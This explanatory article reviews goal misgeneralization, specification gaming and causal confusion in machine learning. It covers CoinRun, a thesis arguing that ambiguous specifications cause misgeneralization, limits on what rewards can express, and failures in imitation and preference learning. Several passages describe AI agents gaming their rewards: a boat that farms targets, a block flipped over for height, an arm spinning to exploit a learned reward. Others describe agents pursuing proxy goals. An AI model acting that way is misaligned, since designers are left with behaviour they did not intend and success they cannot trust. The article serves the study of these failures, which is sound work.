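# Task Specification, Goal Misgeneralization and Causal Confusion

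## What do task specification, goal misgeneralization and causal confusion mean?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Causal confusion is a related failure in which a learner relies on something that was merely correlated with the real cause of success during training. A task specification is whatever a designer gives a learner to convey the task, such as a reward, a set of demonstrations, preferences, a formal expression or a sentence. One hypothesis connecting the three is that a coarse specification fits several tasks, so the learner may settle on the wrong one.

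### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so memorising one route doesn't help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. This kind of training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy was a neural network that took the pixels on the screen as input. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and 0 for everything else.

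In every training level the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agent with no further training. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins only by chance. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

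This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The levels with the coin at the end make up the training distribution, the range of situations the agent learned from. The levels with moved coins belong to a different distribution, of the kind a system may meet in deployment. The right-hand end of the level is a spurious feature because it predicted success in training only through a correlation that could break. "Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation because the two goals call for different behaviour there. This term adapts the "distinguishing levels" of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). The agent met no such level in training, so it could not have been rewarded for pursuing the coin rather than the wall.

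When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or brings reward more often. Predicting the bias in a given case is harder. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained twelve agents, each to reach one coloured shape in a maze. When offered pairs of other objects, these agents tended to favour shape over colour. Both teams trained networks on images of mazes, so the preference seems to depend on details of the set-up that nobody would think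 to include in a description of the task.

Even identifying the proxy an agent has learned takes an experiment. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fit "go right" and "go to the wall" equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent then ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies.

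### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent outside its training distribution earns low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward, R, the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimize, R′, the behavioural objective. The "capably" condition is hard to apply because an incompetent policy also earns low reward, and with enough ingenuity one can find some strange goal that its behaviour serves.

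Their formal answer compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. On one, τ comes from an agent pursuing some reward function; on the other, from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal behind it:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over possible devices d

A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative. The test worked as hoped in a small gridworld. A policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point had a probability of 0.067. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculations soon become intractable in larger environments.

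Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that covers any learning system, including those trained without rewards. They use the usual description of training as a search through a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two functions can score equally well there and still differ on new data, and which one training finds depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform the task well, by a prompt or a little extra training, would be quick compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with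 that goal and consistent with another. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

Apart from scope, the definitions differ on capability. Shah and colleagues require that the system still be able to do the *intended* task, while Langosco and colleagues require only goal-directed behaviour and a low score. The extra condition makes CoinRun a less clear-cut example than it looks. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a helper to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. A helper that saw the raw screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the agent's internal features called the expert more often *without* a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Trinh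 and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Such an agent easily meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Whether it meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly a little tuning could teach it to detect coins, which the experiment did not measure. Shah and colleagues do count CoinRun as an example, and they call their account of capability provisional.

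Researchers mostly use a simpler test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scores each policy on distinguishing levels, using both the true reward and a proxy reward that was not used in training. A low score on the true reward and a high score on the proxy indicate a misgeneralized goal.

### Loss of capability and specification gaming

Another example from Shah and colleagues shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of capability. An agent in a 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, a loss of capability that did little harm. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated skilfully, but it collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy acting at random.

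Specification gaming is easier to mix up with goal misgeneralization. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The best-known case is the boat race CoastRunners, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming it reflected finishing the race. The boat collected targets without finishing the course, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

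The two failures differ in whether the reward is correct. The boat scored very well on the reward its designers had written, but that reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it in levels where the coin had been moved. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization, meaning that several goals are consistent with all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the terms "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

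Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a misspecified task when human judges, rather than a program, do the scoring. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer too, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

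### Causal confusion

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies recorded expert behaviour instead of seeking reward. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use it for cases where a copied policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. They also call this causal misidentification. In their driving example, a network learns from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes when the light is on will match the recordings closely, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. If the dashboard is covered, the same network learns to use the view of the road instead. De Haan and colleagues found causal confusion in simulated control tasks as well as in driving.

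On this account, the network mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so lights the lamp. The hazard is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that rejects the causal label and instead blames covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions carry it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The paper itself treats the problem as unsolved under either name.

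CoinRun is a similar case, since the end of the level accompanied the reward without causing it. But causal confusion and goal misgeneralization can each occur without the other. A car that never brakes has lost an ability but is not pursuing a different goal. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without mistaking a correlate for a cause. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze where keys were scarce, then moved it to mazes where keys were plentiful. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless to it. Keys do open chests, but the agent valued them beyond their use for that purpose.

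### Two senses of "specification"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls CoinRun's goal correctly specified because the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin. In this narrow sense, the specification is just the reward function. Shah and colleagues use the word in much the same way. They write in their subtitle that correct specifications are not enough for correct goals, and DeepMind's summary of the work, by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), is titled *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

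Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, had used "specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. This sense extends naturally to instructions, demonstrations and worked examples, since these also convey the task. By that standard the CoinRun specification was deficient, because the training levels were part of it and all put the coin in the same place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly traces goal misgeneralization to a specification that is *underspecified*.

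*Outer vs inner misalignment* supports the wide sense by pointing out that a policy that receives no further training is unaffected by how the reward function would score new situations. Only the rewards it received and its inductive biases matter. CoinRun's reward function would have scored a coin in mid-level correctly, but no coin appeared there in training. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, arguing that if training optimizes successfully, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an "outer" failure, one that lies in the objective and environment the designers set up. The narrow sense is still useful because it isolates a fault that no amount of care over the reward formula would remove. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid the clash by using the term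 "training strategy", which treats the objective and the choice of training data as separate items.

Part of the dispute over whether specifications cause goal misgeneralization is about what counts as the specification. If only the reward counts, CoinRun already shows that a correct specification can fail. If the training levels count too, the specification can almost always be blamed, since any misgeneralized goal must have been compatible with them. A more substantive question is whether a more expressive medium, one that can distinguish more tasks, reduces ambiguity enough to change what the learner does. Ambiguity here means the degree to which different tasks remain compatible with a specification. A sentence is more expressive than a single success signal. The agent can also still be given the sentence after training if the designer builds a goal-conditioned policy, which receives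 a description of the current task as an input alongside its observations. The CoinRun agent had no such input. If it had received the words "get the coin" in every training level, they would still have accompanied the same runs to the right, and it would take an experiment to find out whether they would have made the agent turn back towards a coin placed mid-level.

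## What does the ambiguity hypothesis claim?

The ambiguity hypothesis is that coarse task specifications cause goal misgeneralization. Giulio Starace set it out in his University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023). On this view, a specification is a compressed version of the task a designer has in mind. Starace expected natural language to compress tasks less than rewards do, and therefore to make goal misgeneralization less likely.

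### From a task to an expression

Starace treats task specification as communication. A requester has a task in mind and gives an actor some representation of it, Z. The actor is a policy π(a | s, Z), so the probability of each action a depends on both the current state s and Z. The actor must be able to perform more than one task, or there would be no point in specifying one. Z doesn't have to list every movement, because requesters usually know what result they want but not the exact sequence of actions that produces it. Z can take any form that conveys the task, even a code number.

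Starace calls the task in the requester's mind a notion, N. The requester uses a language, which in this broad sense includes rewards, to turn the notion into an expression, E. The mapping between notions and expressions is many-to-many. *Intrinsic* compression comes from the limits of the language. If a language cannot express negation, for example, nobody can use it to ask for the absence of something. *Extrinsic* compression comes from the requester, who picks a less detailed expression than the language allows. For example, people say "go to the block" without specifying how to breathe or which leg to lift.

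Leaving out the legs is harmless because the requester doesn't care about them. Compression causes trouble only when it merges tasks the requester would want to keep apart. Starace argues that an underspecified reward merges such tasks, so that the same reward fits several of them. The policy may then rely on a feature that merely correlates with the real cause of success. If that feature is easier to learn than the cause, goal misgeneralization may follow.

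Starace also calls goal misgeneralization a direct consequence of causal confusion. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent is a counterexample to that claim, but not to the weaker claim that ambiguity makes causal confusion more likely.

Putting rewards and sentences in the same slot, Z, raises a more awkward problem. A reward only adjusts the network during training, so the trained CoinRun agent is π(a | s), with no Z, whereas an instructed agent still receives its instruction at deployment. An experiment that compares a sentence with a bare reward therefore changes both the richness of the specification and whether the agent can consult it at deployment. If the instructed agent does better, either difference could be the cause. A code number meaning "coin" would also remain available at deployment, without being a rich language.

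### Why change the specification?

Starace distinguishes three remedies for causal confusion. A designer can intervene on the data to find out which features are real causes, as de Haan and colleagues did. A designer can also vary the training data to break spurious correlations, which Starace identifies as Langosco and colleagues' main approach. The third remedy, which Starace pursues in the thesis, is to use a more expressive specification.

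The argument against interventions is that more and more systems learn offline from fixed recordings, where nobody can intervene to see what would have happened otherwise. Varying the data is simple, and Starace grants that it looks promising because large models have done well with more data. It is easy in CoinRun, which Shah and colleagues modified so that they could choose the range of coin positions in both training and testing. But a designer who doesn't know which correlation is spurious can't tell what to vary, or how much, so more variety might leave the harmful correlation in place.

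This argument implies that language has one advantage. A designer who never noticed that the coin was always next to a wall would still write "get the coin", which rules out the wall as the goal. But this works only for distinctions that the wording happens to make. "Get the coin" doesn't specify whether the agent may destroy something on the way, and the designer has to notice that question before writing a longer instruction to settle it.

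### Entropy and ambiguity

To compare languages, Starace uses entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty in information theory. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the base-2 logarithm gives an answer in bits. Starace claims that an expression carries no more information than the notion behind it, and that, for the same engineering effort, rewards carry less than natural language:

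H(E) ≤ H(N)

H(E for rewards) < H(E for natural language) ≤ H(N)

H(E) is the wrong quantity for the job. It measures how varied the expressions are, while ambiguity is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the actor knows the expression. The measure of that is the conditional entropy, H(N | E). The two are connected by an identity:

H(N | E) = H(N) + H(E | N) − H(E)

The middle term, H(E | N), measures how much a requester's expressions of the same task can vary. If it is large, H(E) can be large without the expressions conveying any more about the task.

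Suppose a robot has four equally likely tasks: fetch the red key, the red ball, the blue key or the blue ball. Identifying the task takes two yes-or-no questions, so it carries 2 bits of information. The table compares four ways of specifying the task, assuming that the expressions within each are used equally often.

| Specification | Entropy of expressions, H(E) | Variety of wording, H(E \| N) | Ambiguity, H(N \| E) |
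|---|---|---|---|
| A signal for colour only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One sentence for each task | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two synonymous sentences for each task | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Eight code words, picked without regard to the task | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The colour signal uses one word for each pair of tasks. A robot that receives "red" still has to choose between a key and a ball, so 1 bit of ambiguity remains. Two synonymous sentences for each task give eight expressions, which have 3 bits of entropy and leave no ambiguity. This breaks the claimed bound, because 3 is greater than 2. The extra bit is the choice between "fetch the red key" and "bring me the red key", which makes no difference to the robot. The random code words also have 3 bits of entropy but don't reduce the robot's uncertainty.

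Starace's bound holds if every task has exactly one expression. H(E | N) is then zero, so ambiguity equals H(N) − H(E), and the language with higher entropy is less ambiguous. But Starace describes the relation between notions and expressions as many-to-many, and natural language has more synonyms than almost any other medium. Entropy is therefore least reliable as a measure of clarity for natural language, the medium Starace favours.

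The argument is easy to repair. The claim should be that natural language leaves less uncertainty about the task than rewards do:

H(N | E for natural language) < H(N | E for rewards)

This version can be false, because its truth depends on which tasks are possible, how likely each one is and how people word their requests. For example, a carelessly written sentence can leave a lot of ambiguity, even though a single success signal leaves none when the requester only ever wants one thing. The PhD thesis *Integrating Natural Language in Sequential Decision Problems* starts from the problem that ordinary language is imprecise and that its ambiguity leads to inconsistent interpretations and invalid decisions.

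Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty of an ideal listener, who knows exactly how the requester uses the language. When two equally likely tasks remain, the entropy is 1 bit, and even this listener guesses right only half the time. A real learner has its own inductive bias. It may favour the intended task by luck when the specification is ambiguous, or miss it when the specification is perfectly clear, for instance because it never learned what "coin" refers to.

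### Are rewards less expressive than language?

Starace argues that rewards should have more intrinsic compression than language because a reward is a single number, while words combine into phrases and can describe a task part by part. Rewards should also have more extrinsic compression because people find them awkward to write. Designers often resort to giving a reward only when the task is complete, or add rewards for intermediate steps that stand in for the real aim.

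In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat reward as a language, as Starace does, and examine its intrinsic limits. In their thought experiment, a designer, Alice, chooses a task and writes a reward function to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on the history before it. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces match Alice's set or ordering. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

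One of the paper's examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going left forever is acceptable and so is going up forever, but mixing the two is not. A smaller version shows why rewards can't capture this kind of task. An agent alternates between two rooms regardless of what it does, and each room has two buttons. Alice wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms. Let A₁ and A₂ be the total discounted reward from always pressing button 1 or button 2 in the first room, and B₁ and B₂ the same for the second room. The acceptable policies earn A₁ + B₂ and A₂ + B₁, and the unacceptable ones earn A₁ + B₁ and A₂ + B₂. Each pair sums to A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever reward Alice assigns to each button in each room.

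Such tasks are not rare, at least in toy environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function suits them all. So Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will work in.

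Most of these limits come from the restriction to Markov rewards, and a designer can often lift it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Four of their conditions are the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires preferences to have a particular structure over time. If u is the value of a history, and a step t comes before the history h, then

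u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on what follows. Under this rule, the first step can change how much the later ones matter, but it can't reverse which of them is better. The button task breaks the rule, since the right button in the second room depends on the one pressed in the first. Bowling and colleagues point to later work by Abel and others in which adding information to the state solves the problem. Here the agent would only need to remember the last button. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four usual axioms are enough: the reward for a step is just the change in value it brings. The drawback is that computing this reward may take a complete memory of the past.

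Another restriction is that the reward must be a single number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They also wrote that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of several objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that maximising a weighted sum can't produce every sensible compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. So no weights select the balanced policy, even though a designer who cared most about the worse of the two scores would want it. They add that a single number can't represent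 some strict priorities, in which no gain in a lesser objective makes up for any loss in a greater one.

Starace cites Vamplew and colleagues when moving away from rewards, but they propose using several numerical rewards, one for each objective, rather than language. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives this proposal formal support. It proves that some multidimensional Markov reward can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies, which a scalar reward can't always do. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that designers will usually find it easier to write several rewards than one that captures everything they care about. This argument is close to Starace's point about extrinsic compression, and it too supports better rewards as much as it supports language.

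Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older one that reward can represent every goal. They are mainly interested in which abilities emerge from maximising some reward, so they could be right about intelligence even if a scalar reward conveys a particular task poorly. They also list a spoken or written remark from a human among the possible sources of reward. In such a system the designer uses language and the agent receives a number, so it is hard to rank language and reward as competing ways to convey a task.

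Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, formally compare the expressiveness of 17 ways of writing objectives. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Often two formalisms can't be ranked because each can express something the other cannot. For example, linear temporal logic builds formulas from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", while reward machines use rewards that change with an internal state. Each can express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive formalisms can represent everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general, so more expressiveness can make a task harder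 to learn.

An English sentence can't be placed in this ranking on its own, because each of the 17 formalisms has a fixed rule for turning an expression into an ordering of policies, while a sentence needs an interpreter. So its expressiveness in practice depends on the system that interprets it. Abel and colleagues do concede to Starace's side that a reward may fail to convey a task that Alice has defined in natural language, because rewards and natural language work at such different levels of abstraction.

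None of these limits explains the standard example of goal misgeneralization. A scalar Markov reward can easily express "get the coin", and CoinRun's reward function does. Suppose the designer was equally likely to want the coin or the end of the level, which makes 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who could read the reward function would know which task was intended. But the agent sees only the rewards it receives in training levels, and these are the same for both tasks, so the full bit of uncertainty remains. A richer kind of reward would leave the same ambiguity if the levels were the same, because the information is lost when the reward function is sampled only on those levels.

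This suggests a better argument for language than expressiveness. A learner that already knows what "coin" means can apply the word to a coin in a place where it has never seen one, so the sentence supplies information that the training levels lack. The argument holds only if the learner gained that knowledge elsewhere, such as from earlier training on text or on other tasks that use the word.

### A multi-task definition

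Starace uses the communication model to develop a third definition of goal misgeneralization. It covers any sequential decision-making, including imitation learning, which makes it broader than Langosco and colleagues' definition and narrower than Shah and colleagues'. Starace argues that goal misgeneralization always involves at least two tasks, the intended one and the one the system pursues instead, so a definition should name both.

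Let C be a set of tasks, and let M(c) measure how well a policy achieves task c, for example by its success rate. A policy that has been asked for c₁ misgeneralizes if there is another task c₂ in C for which, at test time,

average M(c₂) > average M(c₁).

Both tasks must also have some chance of coming up at test time. (The published formula states this condition for c₁ twice, presumably by mistake.) In CoinRun, c₁ is "get the coin" and c₂ is "go to the end". When the coin moves, the agent succeeds at c₂ more often than at c₁, so the definition gives the expected answer. Applying it requires only success rates, which are far easier to obtain than the probabilities in Langosco and colleagues' test for agents.

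But the inequality alone is too broad. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key and open a door with it, and it always gets the key but opens the door only nine times in ten. Its success rate is 100% for "pick up the key" and 90% for the full task, so this counts as goal misgeneralization under the formula, even though the robot is pursuing the right goal and sometimes failing. A policy that almost always fails, achieving the wrong task 2% of the time and the right one 1% of the time, also qualifies.

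Starace's wording is stricter than the formula. It requires successful training on the intended goal and *capable* pursuit of the other one, meaning a score significantly higher than the scores for most other goals in C. That standard depends on what else is in C, so adding enough impossible goals makes almost any policy look capable by comparison. The proxy goal poses a similar problem. CoinRun's designers only requested the coin, so someone has to add "go to the end" to the list of possible tasks after noticing what the agent does.

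A few additions to the definition would deal with most of these problems. It should require the policy to do well on c₁ in training and to reach some absolute level of success on c₂ in the new setting, and it should limit the comparison to distinguishing situations. The definition would then resemble the simpler test in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

### The thesis's experiments

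Starace worked on the thesis from summer 2022 to October 2023 and later published an excerpt with the caveat that it made no claim to correctness or strong confidence. The excerpt presents the theory without experimental results. According to the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the project also included programs to train and evaluate models and a modified version of BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which agents follow written instructions. Two demonstration videos have the instructions "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key".

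The README gives no success rates and does not compare instructed agents with agents that receive no instructions. A video of an agent reaching a key after being told to is also weak evidence about goal misgeneralization unless the scene contains something else the agent could have learned to pursue. The public account of the thesis therefore states the hypothesis but does not test it, and the evidence has to come from other researchers' experiments with instructed agents and robots.

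## How does a learner come to rely on a spurious feature?

When a spurious feature and the real cause predict success equally well in training, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it relies on. In many cases, it relies on the one that is easier to learn. Starace holds that a spurious feature must be easier to learn than the cause for the learner to rely on it, but experiments have also found learners relying on spurious features that were no easier.

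A small example shows how a tie gets broken. Suppose a learner predicts success by adding up two inputs, a cause c and a spurious feature s, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

prediction = w₁ · c + w₂ · s

If c and s are equal in every training example, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit perfectly, but only the first pair still works when c and s differ. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. If both weights start at zero, they grow together and end up equal. If the task stays the same but the spurious input is twice as large, perhaps because it is brighter on the screen, its weight grows twice as fast. Each unit of that weight also counts double, so the spurious input ends up supplying four fifths of the prediction.

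### Why extra observations can make an imitator worse

In their classic 2019 experiments on imitation, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the imitator saw in five standard control tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper, two simulated control problems, the action was an extra number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it was a small symbol on the screen. Other imitators, with identical networks and the same demonstrations, saw random noise instead of the number, or the ordinary game screen without the symbol.

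Both groups learned to predict the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. But the imitators with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others did but played worse.

Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. In the recordings, the expert had a reason for that previous action. Once the imitator is in control, the previous action is its own, so an imitator that relies on it will tend to repeat its mistakes. The previous step is also a confounder in the sense introduced earlier. It influences everything in the next observation, so even details the expert ignores will correlate with the expert's next action.

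De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some imitators received the car's recent path as input and others did not. Those that received it predicted the recorded driving better, but they drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38, with wide variation). Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal this problem, because the expert is driving in those too.

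### Finding the causes by intervention

Statistical analysis of the recordings did not identify the true causes when De Haan and colleagues tried it in MountainCar. Two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant feature shared 0.654 bits. The standard next step is to measure what each feature adds once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, all three fell below 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant feature scored slightly higher than the true causes. The previous state and action determine the car's position exactly, so the position adds almost no information, even though the expert is looking at it. A standard causal discovery algorithm would classify none of the three features as a cause.

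De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions to find which features cause the expert's actions. If each of n features either is or isn't a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They trained a single network on random subsets of the features, hiding the rest and marking which ones it could see, which gave them a policy for every subset. To choose the right subset, they either ran the policies and compared their total rewards, or asked the expert what to do in states where the policies disagreed most. Their encoding of Pong screens as 30 numbers allows over a billion subsets, so they estimated a separate score for each feature instead of trying every combination.

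Running the policies identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. It also raised performance in Pong and UpNDown to the level of imitators trained without the extra symbol. Querying the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. It did not work on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues attribute to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. Both kinds of intervention give the learner information that the demonstrations lacked. In Starace's terms, they make the specification less ambiguous without changing the learner's bias.

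The method needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant features. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several features, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The method also assumes that the same features matter in every state. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give a medical counterexample in *ReCCoVER*. Arm pain should count when treating a patient with an injured arm, but it should not decide the treatment of a patient with a heart attack. Their method takes a trained reinforcement learning agent, forces individual features to unusual values, and checks whether a policy that ignores some features would do better.

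Later work made the remedy less demanding by narrowing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that copy the previous action, but it needs no data beyond the recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only on an episode's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

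*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the failure to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. The shift is driven by features that predict actions well but create feedback loops. The paper proposes measuring the shift and correcting for it, without searching for a causal graph. Both sides agree that if the expert acts on something the imitator can't observe, the failure persists even with unlimited data.

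### Learning the wrong reward from preferences

When preferences specify the task, a person compares pairs of trajectories, and a network learns a reward function r that explains the choices. The usual model is

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories. A policy then trains on the learned reward. The comparisons constrain r only on behaviour that appears in them, while the policy is free to go anywhere that r is high.

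Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot arms. One had to reach a target, one to feed a patient and one to scratch an itch. The researchers used a known true reward to generate 52,326 error-free comparisons, and gave the network all the information needed to infer that reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
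|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so weak policy training can't explain the gap. In the reaching task, the policy folded up the arm and spun it. Fast movement went with high reward only slightly more often than not in the training comparisons, so the learned reward rose only slightly with speed. But spinning reached speeds far above those in the data, where the bonus for speed grew large enough to outweigh the reward for reaching the target. A spurious feature can therefore mislead a policy even if it predicts reward less well than the cause does in training, as long as the policy can later push that feature to extremes.

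In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer. The network learned to reward the backward movement, and the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. This mistake was subtler because distance to the mouth is a real cause of reward, but the network had used it in the wrong form. Removing irrelevant inputs therefore didn't help with feeding, although each removal improved the result in the reaching task.

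Random errors in the preferences made the policies much worse while accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Larger reward networks did not reliably help. In the scratching task, the only change that helped much was an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched properly. The network already had the positions and forces that define a proper scratch, but it hadn't learned to combine them. Tien and colleagues suspect that simpler correlations prevented it from doing so, which fits Starace's condition well.

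Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study reward confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. A network can then learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

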